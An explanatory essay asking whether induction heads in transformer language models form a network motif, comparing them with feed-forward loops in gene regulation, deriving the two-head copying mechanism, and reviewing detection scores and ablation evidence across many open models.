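# Induction heads as a network motif: do they recur because transformers need to copy from context?

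## What is a network motif, and why might an induction head be one?

An induction head is a small part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. If a pair of words has occurred once in a text and the first word appears again, an induction head raises the probability that the second will follow. Researchers have reported such heads in many separately trained models, and some have proposed that they are a network motif, meaning a small pattern of connections that recurs across networks and has a definite function. The term comes from systems biology, where it described the wiring of gene regulation. Calling the induction head a motif in this full sense means claiming that it recurs because of its function, which is a stronger claim than that it recurs.

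### The parts of a language model

A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This next-token prediction is the only task in the first and longest stage of training. The loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that lower the average loss over a very large body of text.

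A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer in turn computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among that position and the ones before it. It then adds to the current position's stream a transformed mixture of what those positions hold, weighted by the attention each one gets. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token much of this attention. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and a large model can have thousands in all.

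An example shows what an induction head does with this machinery:

> Professor Okonjo missed the ferry, so the harbourmaster telephoned Professor

The last token, "Professor", also appears at the start of the line, followed by "Okonjo". At the last position, an induction head attends to "Okonjo" and raises its probability as the next token. In the usual notation, the text has the form [A][B] … [A], and the head favours [B]. The rule doesn't depend on what A and B mean. If the tokenizer splits the surname into "Ok" and "onjo", the rule applies twice, once after "Professor" and once after "Ok".

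Without the start of the line, a model might give this surname a probability of one in a thousand. If copying raises that to one half, the loss on the token falls from 6.9 to 0.69. To copy, the induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came just before it. Together, the two heads form the induction circuit.

This kind of copying is a simple case of in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt to predict better without changing the weights. Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways that are easy to confuse. One compares the loss early and late in a long text, for instance at the 50th and 500th tokens. If the model uses the earlier text, its loss should be lower on later tokens, on average. The other measures accuracy on a task demonstrated by examples in the prompt, such as "sea: mer, bread: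 pain, house:", where the right continuation is "maison". Literal copying directly helps lower the loss on later tokens, but it is less clear how it would help with the translation task, where the answer appears nowhere in the prompt.

### Counting patterns in gene networks

Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the rate at which a gene makes its product. Some transcription factors act on the genes for other transcription factors, so biologists can draw the system as a network, with a node for each gene (or group of genes switched on together) and an arrow from each regulator to what it regulates. By 2002, the map for the bacterium *Escherichia coli* was good enough for biologists to look for recurring parts.

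In *Network Motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) defined motifs statistically. They counted how often each connected pattern of three or four nodes appeared in a network and compared the counts with those in randomised versions of it. There are 13 possible patterns of three nodes and 199 of four. A pattern qualified as a motif if the chance of finding it at least as often in a randomised network was below 1%.

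The method of randomisation matters a great deal. Milo and colleagues kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing arrows, so that a pattern could not look significant merely because a few genes have many connections. When they tested four-node patterns, they also kept the real counts of all the three-node ones, since otherwise a larger pattern could be significant only because it contains a significant smaller one.

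The feed-forward loop was the only three-node pattern that qualified as a motif in *E. coli*. In it, a regulator X acts on a second regulator Y, and both act on a target Z. The real network had 424 nodes and 519 arrows and contained 40 such loops, while the randomised versions averaged 7, with a standard deviation of 3. Yeast had 70 loops against an expected 11. The neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* also had more than expected, though by a smaller margin (125 against 90). The excess was much larger in one class of electronic chips, where one circuit had 424 loops against an expected 2. Food webs had fewer loops than expected by chance. Milo and colleagues concluded that networks that process information share structures that networks that carry energy lack.

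They were more careful about function, writing that motifs may act as elementary computing circuits or may more generally arise from the constraints under which a network evolved. They also conceded that their method would miss any pattern that is important but not unusually common. The count for the feed-forward loop therefore shows that something besides chance and the number of connections per gene produced it, but doesn't identify the cause.

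### From a pattern to a function

Earlier the same year, Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002) studied *E. coli* alone in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*. They sorted the 40 loops by whether the direct effect of X on Z has the same sign as the indirect effect through Y. The signs match in 34 loops, which they called coherent, and are opposite in the other 6. The randomised networks averaged 4.4 coherent loops and 2.5 of the other kind, so nearly all of the excess is in coherent loops. Shen-Orr and colleagues took this as a hint of functional design, and they modelled how a coherent loop behaves over time when Z has an AND gate, meaning the cell makes Z only while X and Y are both active.

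Suppose a signal switches X on at time zero. X can act on Z at once, but Y first has to build up. Let the cell make Y at a constant rate β and lose it at a rate α times the amount present. Then

dY/dt = β − αY, which gives Y(t) = S(1 − e^(−αt)), with S = β/α.

Here S is the steady level that Y approaches. Production of Z begins when Y reaches some threshold K, and solving for that moment gives the delay:

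T = (1/α) · ln[S / (S − K)].

If the threshold is half the steady level, T equals (ln 2)/α. This is the half-life of Y, the time in which half of the protein would disappear if production stopped. Shen-Orr and colleagues use this threshold in their model, where they set the loss rate to 1 and the threshold to 0.5. If the bacterium does not actively break down a protein, the protein is diluted as the cell grows and divides, and its half-life is about one cell generation.

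If a signal lasts only half of a half-life, Y reaches just 29% of its steady level and the cell makes no Z. If the signal lasts three half-lives, Y reaches seven eighths of its steady level, and the cell starts making Z after the first half-life. When this signal ends, X becomes inactive, the AND gate closes and Z production stops immediately, even though plenty of Y remains.

A plain chain, in which X acts on Y and Y acts on Z, would filter out the same brief signals. The direct arrow from X to Z makes a difference when the signal ends. After the same long signal, the chain would keep making Z for another 0.8 half-lives, until Y fell below the threshold. Shen-Orr and colleagues pointed out this slower shutdown, and it makes their account of the loop's function more convincing than the count alone could.

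The prediction also held in living cells. In 2003, Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon examined the loop that controls the genes *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose (*The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*). Output started about 20 minutes later after the signal molecule arrived than in a comparable system without the loop, but there was no extra lag after the signal went away. Stray pulses of this signal last roughly as long when the bacteria move from one growth condition to another, so the delay fits a problem the organism faces.

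The same three arrows behave quite differently if either X or Y is enough to switch Z on (an OR gate). The loop then responds at once and keeps going for a while after the signal stops. The *E. coli* genes for the flagella, the filaments with which the bacterium swims, work roughly like this, with a delay of about an hour in switching off. Wiring alone therefore does not determine function. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, found the same for the bi-fan, a common four-node pattern.

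The loops also seem to have evolved independently, which is further evidence that they recur because of their function. Similar target genes in different organisms are often regulated by the same type of loop, but with unrelated transcription factors. If the loops were all copies of one ancestral loop, their regulators should be related to one another, and mostly they are not. Alon's laboratory, on the Weizmann Institute's *Network motifs* page, suggests that evolution converged on these circuits repeatedly, perhaps because they are the simplest and most robust ones for the job. Repeated independent origin makes a historical accident unlikely, but a constraint common to all the lineages could also produce the same pattern.

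Later usage has not always separated whether a pattern recurs from whether it has a function. *Network hypermotifs in biological systems*, a 2026 review, defines motifs as "recurrent, functionally significant patterns". Under that definition, calling induction heads a motif assumes that they have a function, which is still in dispute.

### Motifs in artificial networks

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to artificial neural networks. The essay is based mostly on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and makes three claims, all labelled speculative. The first is that the basic units of a network are features, meaning directions in a layer's activity that match some recognisable property of the input, such as a curve. The second is that features joined by weights form circuits that researchers can study rigorously. The third, universality, is that "analogous features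 and circuits form across models and tasks".

Olah and colleagues used the word "motif" for an abstract pattern that kept reappearing in the circuits they studied. One of their examples is a pathway for recognising dogs. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads along two separate routes, which inhibit each other, and then merges the routes into a unit that responds to either direction. They called this pattern "unioning over cases". They thought that studying motifs might eventually matter more than studying single circuits, because understanding a motif makes it easier to understand every network that contains it.

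They took the concept from biology but did not compare counts against a randomised baseline, and it isn't obvious how to construct one for a transformer. The biological method requires a sparse network, in which each connection is either present or absent. In a transformer, every head can in principle use whatever any head in an earlier layer has added to the residual stream, and training changes only the strengths of these connections. Counting induction circuits therefore requires either deciding how strong a connection has to be or identifying the heads by their behaviour.

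Choosing a baseline is also difficult. A network with random weights is a very weak baseline, because its heads follow no useful rule and almost any consistent behaviour would stand out. Comparing models from separate training runs seems more informative.

Universality concerns that comparison, and Olah and colleagues described their own evidence for it as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four well-known vision networks, along with units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail. Some low-level features also formed in networks trained on images of places instead of objects. For stronger evidence, they wrote, researchers would have to characterise a feature properly in several models and make sure that it is the same feature in each, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same pictures. Researchers would then have to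 show that the same weights connect the same features every time. Five years later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) still treated universality as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Unboxing the Black Box*.

An induction head is in some ways a better candidate motif than anything in the vision work. Its behaviour has a short, exact description, which researchers can check in any transformer language model by feeding it a repeated sequence. The basic circuit has only two heads. Copying is also obviously useful, because names and phrases often recur in ordinary text. That obviousness should perhaps make us a little suspicious, because it is easy to think of a plausible purpose for almost any structure once someone has described what it does.

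### Four conditions for a motif with a functional explanation

The four conditions below are a working test for whether a structure in a neural network is a motif whose function explains its presence. None of these works provides a ready test, so the conditions combine biologists' practice with the standard that Olah and colleagues set for universality. Others might well choose different conditions.

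To meet the **recurrence** criterion, induction heads should form in many separately trained models, preferably ones that differ in size, training text and developer. Ordinary transformers that learn from ordinary text without ever forming induction heads would be evidence against recurrence, as would a finding that the heads occur in only one family of models. Separate training runs are only partly like the unrelated gene lineages in *E. coli* and yeast. The runs start from different random weights, but they usually share an architecture, a training method and much of their text, and any of these could be why the same structure keeps forming.

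Instances of a motif should have the same parts in the same arrangement. For induction heads, this means a previous-token head feeding an induction head in a later layer. Biologists define a motif by its wiring, so its instances meet this condition by definition. Researchers who work on transformers often identify an induction head by where it attends, so two heads could pass the same behavioural test but depend on different components in earlier layers. If that turned out to be common, "induction head" would name a behaviour that several mechanisms can produce.

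**Shared function.** The structure should serve the same function in every model that has it. Attending to the right token is not enough, since a head can do so and still have little effect on the prediction. Researchers usually test function by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component of a trained model to see what depends on it. If ablating induction heads ruined copying in one model, left it intact in a second and damaged some unrelated ability in a third, the heads would have the same structure but different functions, as feed-forward loops with AND gates and OR gates do.

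**The structure's function must explain why it is there.** This condition could fail even if the other three hold. Induction heads might form everywhere, with the same parts and the same effect, because the architecture makes them easy for training to find, and the help with copying might be a side benefit. Ruling this out requires varying how much copying helps. If the functional explanation is right, induction heads should not form in a model trained on text where copying from context never improves a prediction. If they formed anyway, that would be evidence against the explanation.

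This condition also requires considering alternatives. If a model copied equally well by some other means, that would suggest that the need to copy explains why a network has some copying mechanism, but not why it has induction heads. Comparing the feed-forward loop with the plain chain dealt with part of this problem by identifying what the extra arrow adds. The case for induction heads needs a similar comparison with other ways a network could copy.

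## How does an induction head work?

An induction head follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], so it has to attend to [B] because of the token before it. But heads select positions by what the residual stream there contains, and when a text first enters the model, the stream at [B] contains nothing about [A]. Trained transformers solve this with two heads in different layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out this mechanism from the weights of a very small model with two layers of 12 heads each. They made the model simple enough to analyse algebraically by leaving out the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which in an ordinary transformer process each position separately after each attention layer. A few months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, devised tests to find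 the same kind of head in larger models.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i, which in the small models is a list of 768 numbers. Each head has four weight matrices, and two of them determine where it attends. The query matrix Q turns the stream at the current position into a list of 64 numbers called a query. The key matrix K turns the stream at each candidate position j into a key of the same length. The head scores a position by multiplying the query and the key entry by entry and adding up the results:

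score(i, j) = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ QᵀK xⱼ

A function called the softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to one:

attention(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / Σₖ e^score(i, k)

The sum runs over position i and every position before it. Most implementations also divide the scores by a constant, but the weights can absorb it.

The other two matrices determine what the head copies. The value matrix V reads 64 numbers from the stream at each position, and the output matrix O turns them back into 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at position i:

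output(i) = Σⱼ attention(i, j) · OV xⱼ

Q and K affect only where the head attends, and O and V affect only what it moves once the attention is settled. To illustrate this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once, recording where every head attends, and then running it again with those patterns held fixed. On the second run, the output of a model without MLP layers is a linear function of the input tokens, apart from a rescaling step that they set aside.

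The separation limits what one head can do. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends from "in" and from "at" back to "keep" to help predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The information it copies depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

This limitation does not impair induction, because the head can find the right position without using the identity of B and can copy B without using the identity of A.

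### The two heads, step by step

The previous-token head comes first. Its scores depend mainly on position, and it gives most of its attention to the position just before the current one. Let e(t) be the embedding of token t, meaning the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model, and let P be the previous-token head's product OV. After the first layer, the stream at position j is roughly

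xⱼ = e(tⱼ) + P e(tⱼ₋₁) + whatever other heads have added.

In the sentence about the harbourmaster, the position of "Okonjo" now holds "Okonjo" itself and a record that "Professor" came before it. The record has to be distinguishable from the token so that a later head can distinguish a position that holds "Professor" from one that follows it. Each head writes in only 64 of the 768 available dimensions, which leaves room to keep the two apart. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found this arrangement in similar two-layer models, in a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. The previous-token head copied its information into a new part of the stream, and the induction head's query and key matrices mapped it back to the usual token embedding.

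In the second layer, the induction head computes its scores from these enriched streams. Both the current position and the candidate position now hold a token and a record of its predecessor, so multiplying out the score gives four comparisons. The head could compare the current token with the candidate token, for example, which would lead it to earlier copies of [A]. An induction head's weights make a different comparison dominate, the one between the current token and the candidate's predecessor:

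score(i, j) ≈ e(tᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK P e(tⱼ₋₁)

The score is high when tᵢ and tⱼ₋₁ are the same token. The query carries the current token, "Professor", and the key at "Okonjo" carries the token before it, also "Professor", so the two match. The token at position j, which the head is about to copy, doesn't appear in the formula.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because a later head builds its keys from what an earlier head wrote. The earlier head has to be in an earlier layer so that its output is already in the residual stream when the induction head computes its keys. In Q-composition, the later head builds its queries this way, and some models have induction heads that use Q-composition and work by shifting information about positions.

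The last step is copying. The induction head adds OV e(tⱼ) to the current stream, and at the end of the model the unembedding matrix U converts the stream into logits. These are unnormalised scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns them into probabilities. The head's direct effect on the logits is

U · OV · e(tⱼ), multiplied by attention(i, j).

For the head to copy, the largest entry in this list should belong to tⱼ. The stream at "Okonjo" also contains the record of "Professor", and the head would pass that on too if its value matrix read it (V-composition). In the small model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, removing all V-composition effects made little difference to the loss.

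### An example with four tokens

Suppose an induction head processes the sequence A B C A, giving a score of 5 to a match and 0 to anything else. At the second A, the scores and attention are as follows.

| Position | Token | Recorded previous token | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

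The attention on B is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98. In a text of 1,000 tokens with one match, there would be 999 other positions, and the same score would give B an attention of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 999), or about 0.13. Raising the match score to 10 would increase it to about 0.96.

In general, if a single match competes with n − 1 positions that score zero, the score it needs to receive a share a of the attention is

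score = ln(n − 1) + ln[a / (1 − a)].

The match score therefore has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the context length, rising by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase. To give B 98% of the attention, the head needs a score of about 5 in a context of four tokens, 10.8 in one of 1,000 and 12.9 in one of 8,192, the context length of the models Olsson and colleagues trained.

An induction head can become almost useless when its attention is spread across other tokens. Raising the probability of "Okonjo" from one in a thousand to one half requires adding 6.9 to its logit. Suppose a head adds 6.9 when 98% of its attention is on the surname. With 13% there, it would add only 0.9, and the probability would rise to about one in 400.

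When A has occurred several times, the head works like a rough count of the tokens that followed it. If B followed A twice and D followed it once, all three positions match equally well, so B gets two thirds of the matching attention and D gets one third.

If a head scored every position at zero when nothing matched, it would copy a faint mixture of the whole text. The heads that Elhage and colleagues studied avoid this by attending to the first position, which holds a special start token, and copying almost nothing from it. The start token also needs a fairly high score. If it scores 10 and the other 999 positions score zero, it gets 96% of the attention, and a match has to score clearly more than 10 to draw the attention away. A match that scored 15 would get 99%.

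### How well do trained models fit this description?

Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head in their model reads what each first-layer head writes. For keys, the measure is

‖QᵀK P‖ / (‖QᵀK‖ · ‖P‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and P now stands for the OV product of any first-layer head. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices. At first, the only substantial composition they saw was between one previous-token head and several second-layer heads, all of which turned out to be induction heads. They later found a bug in their code. The corrected results showed the same connection but also some others, and two of the induction heads relied on an additional first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Even in the model that gave the standard description, then, some induction heads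 were more complicated than the description.

Scherlis tested the description by replacing a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and comparing the effect on the loss with the effect of ablating the head. An ideal pattern that captured everything useful about where the head attends would recover 100% of the loss difference. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that attends to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%. Letting the pattern also match on two tokens, as in [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], recovered another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the attention's contribution unexplained.

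The fit is closer in models that learn only to copy. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs on lists of items and labels. Each list ended by repeating one of the items, and the model had to supply that item's label. With only 32 tokens and 32 positions, they could display the whole mechanism as a few grids of numbers. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it. In the second, the current token attends to the position where the first layer retrieved a copy of that token, and the final layer outputs the token at that position.

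Muşat and colleagues then simplified the architecture further and proved that, under idealised training conditions, its weights can vary along only 19 independent dimensions. Training produced large values in just three of these, one for each step of the circuit. A model restricted to those three learned the task in almost the same way. The circuit is therefore a complete mechanism for this task, since it works without the rest of the network. But the task requires little else, because the right answer is always the token after the earlier copy. Ordinary text requires many other kinds of prediction, and a head that also contributes to those could easily look messier.

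*Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, a 2026 benchmark that replaces words with random vectors, gives a similar result with several heads per layer. It reports previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, both of which appear as the model learns the task.

### Measuring matching and copying

Reading the circuit from the weights is laborious, so researchers mostly identify induction heads by numerical scores. The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. Take a sequence of L random tokens and repeat it once, so that position L + i holds the same token as position i. An induction head at position L + i should attend to position i + 1. The score is the average attention it pays there:

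prefix-matching score = (1/L) · Σᵢ attention(L + i, i + 1), for i from 1 to L.

Olsson and colleagues used sequences of 25 random tokens repeated four times after a start token. They left out the most and least common tokens in the vocabulary and averaged the scores over 10 such sequences. A perfect induction head would score 1, while a head that spread its attention evenly over one of these sequences would score about 0.03.

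Not all papers define the prefix-matching score the same way. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes it as attention to the earlier [A] instead of to the [B] that followed. A head that only attends to earlier copies of the current token would score near 1 under that definition and near 0 under the one above. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) avoids the confusion by computing both quantities and giving them different names.

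The copying score measures the effect on the prediction. Olsson and colleagues ran each head on 25 random tokens and converted its output directly into logits. They subtracted the average logit and counted only increases. Let f be the share of the total increase, among the tokens in the sample, that goes to the token the head attends to. They scaled their score so that −1 means the head raises only other tokens and 1 means it raises only the attended one. The simplest formula with this range is

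copying score = 2f − 1.

A head needs to do well on both scores to count as an induction head. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues excluded a few heads that attend to the right token but have negative copying scores. The copying score includes only what a head contributes to the logits directly, so a head that helps with copying through later layers might still score low.

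The eigenvalue test looks for copying in the weights themselves, without running the model on any text. Let E be the matrix of all token embeddings. The product U · OV · E is then a very large table with one entry for each pair of tokens, showing how much attending to one token raises the logit of the other. An eigenvector of this table is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue λ is that multiple. If λ is positive, the tokens in the combination broadly raise their own logits. The test compares the sum of the eigenvalues with the sum of their sizes:

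(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) / (|λ₁| + |λ₂| + …)

The ratio is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive, and near 0 for random weights, which have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The numerator equals the sum of the table's diagonal, which is the total amount by which tokens raise their own logits.

Elhage and colleagues warned that a high ratio doesn't prove that a head copies every token. In a two-token vocabulary, for example, attending to the first token might raise its own logit by 4 and lower the second's by 2, while attending to the second raises the first's by 3 and lowers its own by 1. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the ratio is a perfect 1, but the head never favours the second token. The ratio shows at most that a head copies on average. Heads that do no induction often copy too. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads passed the test.

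Elhage and colleagues applied the same ratio to the matching side of the circuit, the table Eᵀ QᵀK P E, to separate induction heads from other copying heads. Positive eigenvalues in this table mean that the head prefers positions whose previous token equals the current one. All the induction heads in their two-layer model had ratios close to 1 on both tables. The researchers considered whether this result was circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. But strong composition could also have come with negative eigenvalues, so the result supports their account.

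### Defining induction heads by what they do

Olsson and colleagues admitted that the first paper had been vague about what counts as an induction head, describing a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. For the second paper, they defined an induction head purely by its behaviour, as any head that shows both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. They did this mainly because they wanted to study models with up to 13 billion parameters, and weights are much harder to analyse once MLP layers can transform what passes from one head to another.

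Testing on random tokens helps rule out a simpler explanation. Some heads in one-layer models attend to earlier tokens that would be plausible continuations, and copy them. For instance, when such a model reads the fragment "R", a head may attend to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph". On ordinary text, this can look like induction. In a random sequence, no token is a more plausible continuation than any other, so a head can find the right one only from the order in which the tokens appeared earlier.

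The scores form a continuum, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an induction head if it is above the 95th percentile on both scores. The study used this test to check that the ten heads it had linked to a user's stated opinion were not merely copying a word from the prompt, and none of them qualified as an induction head. A relative cut-off is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be a poor way to show that a model has induction heads at all, because 5% of heads will always exceed each threshold. In a model with 1,000 heads, two or three would exceed both by chance even if the scores were unrelated.

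There is good evidence that the behavioural scores track the mechanism in small models. In the small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues found that the copying score correlates well with the eigenvalue ratio, and that the prefix-matching score correlates well with a measure of how strongly the head matches the current token against what earlier previous-token heads wrote. In larger models, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that where heads attend correlates with how much they contribute causally to copying. That supports using attention to find heads that copy, but it doesn't establish how those heads find the right position.

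The keys of a head with a high prefix-matching score might depend on one previous-token head, on several, or on a head that covers the last few tokens. The head might match only identical tokens or also similar ones. Good performance on random tokens also doesn't show what a head mostly does on ordinary text. The test can also miss heads. Olsson and colleagues forgot to put a start token before the sequences in their copying test, and they note that without one, some heads that match prefixes on real text get unusually low scores.

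Ablating a previous-token head can show whether an induction head depends on it, but only if later attention patterns are free to change. In their main ablation experiments, Olsson and colleagues recorded every head's attention pattern, then held these patterns fixed while they removed one head at a time. This isolates what the removed head copies. But if they remove a previous-token head, the induction head in the next layer still attends to the right place, because its pattern was recorded while the previous-token head was intact. If the patterns are instead recomputed after the removal and the induction head stops attending to [B], the previous-token head was supplying information used in the induction head's keys.

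## How widely have induction heads been found?

Recurrence is the easiest of the four conditions to test, because the prefix-matching score requires only a trained model and a repeated random sequence. The evidence begins with a 2022 survey of 34 language models by Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. All were decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers. Six larger ones ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

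Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer and in none of the ordinary one-layer models, as the two-layer mechanism predicts. Three heads that Olsson and colleagues examined closely in their 13-billion-parameter model had prefix-matching scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. Induction heads also formed in a second set of small models that the researchers trained only on internet books, instead of a mixture of web pages, books and code.

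The survey is better evidence that induction heads exist than that large models depend on them, because the researchers ablated heads in the small models but not in the six larger ones. One reason was that the compute needed to ablate every head grows faster than the size of the model.

### High scores, uneven effects

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, extended the survey to eight small models that anyone can download, from three families: GPT-2 from OpenAI, OPT from Meta and Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI. The best head in each model had a prefix-matching score between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011.

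The study then ablated the top head in each model and measured the effect on a synthetic copying task. For comparison, it ablated 24 random heads, one at a time. In the table, a positive change means copying got worse, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the top head's effect exceeded the average effect of the random heads.

| Model | Top prefix-matching score | Change in copying after ablation | z |
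|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.946 | 0.097 | −0.09 |
| GPT-2 | 0.935 | −0.056 | −1.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.964 | 0.009 | 0.08 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.466 | 9.57 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.039 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.413 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.652 | 4.25 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.094 | 2.07 |

The effect is clear in only three of the eight models, OPT-125M and the two larger Pythias. GPT-2 Medium's top head has a higher score than OPT-125M's, but removing it makes almost no difference, so heads with the same signature may not play the same role in every model. In the five models without a clear effect, ablating the MLP block in the same layer did more damage than ablating the head. Saldaña Ulloa therefore concludes that induction circuits contribute to copying, but does not conclude that attention matters more than the MLPs.

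Ablating the top induction head in Pythia-70M did a lot of damage, but the effects of ablating random heads varied so much that the result doesn't stand out. The model has only 48 heads, so a random sample of 24 could easily include a previous-token head, which the induction head may need. The sample would then be a poor control because it would include part of the induction circuit.

The weak results in other models don't show that their induction heads are inactive either. Before ablation, the models' scores on the copying task ranged from −11.4 to −17.7, with lower scores meaning better copying. Even the most damaging ablation removed only about an eighth of the benefit. If several heads copy the same token, the others can still copy it after one is removed.

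Two papers provide some direct evidence of such redundancy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 heads with induction scores above 0.3 in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters, measured on sequences of 128 tokens. Models with a separate built-in component for copying had only 4, although they copied better. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that heads in Pythia-160M compensated for one another, with the induction scores of some rising as those of others fell. Researchers probably have to ablate many induction heads at once to find out what they do in a large model.

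### Larger open models

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B (Meta), Mistral-7B (Mistral), Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) and Gemma-2-9B (Google). They showed each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. An induction head should favour the word that followed it in the list. Averaging over 5,000 shuffled lists removed the effect of words that are related in meaning.

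The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma all gave the following word a higher probability than the other words in the list. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores reduced this preference. When the number of heads removed rose from one to 100, the probability of the correct word fell from 0.0042 to 0.0002 in Qwen, from 0.043 to 0.014 in Mistral and from 0.0035 to 0.0016 in Gemma. Removing 100 random heads generally raised the probability, so the drop was not just the result of damaging the model.

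Even before ablation, Llama gave the following word a probability of only about 0.0006, less than an even guess among the 500 words would give. But a single repeated word in a long random list is a weak cue. In a second experiment, the prompt showed several lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy a new list. Ablating induction heads hurt both Llama and Qwen more than ablating random heads did. Mistral and Gemma didn't learn this task reliably. So whether a model seems to need its induction heads can depend on the test.

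The induction scores in this study are harder to interpret than its ablations. Bajaj and colleagues report that most heads in a model score about the same, with an average of 0.34 in the base version of Llama and a standard deviation of only 0.05. By the cut-off of 0.3 in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, most of Llama's heads would be induction heads. Attention spread evenly over their sequences would score below 0.001, so it can't explain the high average. Other studies instead find a few strong heads among many weak ones. The difference may come from how the researchers computed the scores, and I would not rely much on these averages to count induction heads.

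*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a more typical result for Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model in the same family. The model's strongest induction head scores 0.94, and three others stand out in other layers. On ordinary text, the strongest head is almost inactive, as one would expect of a head that acts only when something repeats. It ranks 203rd of the model's 208 heads on a measure taken at each occurrence of a token.

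The largest open model in these studies is LLaMA-2-70B. In *FlexModel*, Choi, Asif and colleagues (2023) gave it 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and found heads with high induction scores in the middle layers. Their purpose was to demonstrate software for inspecting models spread over several processors, and they didn't ablate the heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* provides causal evidence for the much smaller Llama-2-7B, because it located the model's token-copying heads by intervening on them. There is less evidence for OLMo, a family of fully open models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) screened a version with about one billion parameters alongside Pythia-1B. In Pythia-1B, the effect of ablating random heads depended so much on which heads were drawn that the paper recommends at least five draws in such cases.

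Induction heads appear at different depths in different models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found them mostly in the early and middle layers of 12 models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models and found high scores scattered across many layers in the larger Pythias, but concentrated in bands of middle and late layers in Qwen2.5. It attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. But the two families also differ in training text and many other ways, so the comparison can't show that this is the cause. Studies can also disagree about the same model. *Architecture, Not Scale* places the dominant head of Pythia-160M in layer 8, while Saldaña Ulloa places it in layer 4. The circuit only requires one of its two heads to be in an earlier layer than the other, so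 variation in depth doesn't count against recurrence.

A more serious limitation is that many of these studies measure only where heads attend. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends this practice, citing earlier evidence that nearly all heads copy to some extent, so copying scores do little to distinguish induction heads from other heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that a measure of attention alone was worse at identifying the training examples that strengthen induction heads. Some heads attend to the right token but then lower its probability, so counts based on attention alone are probably somewhat too high.

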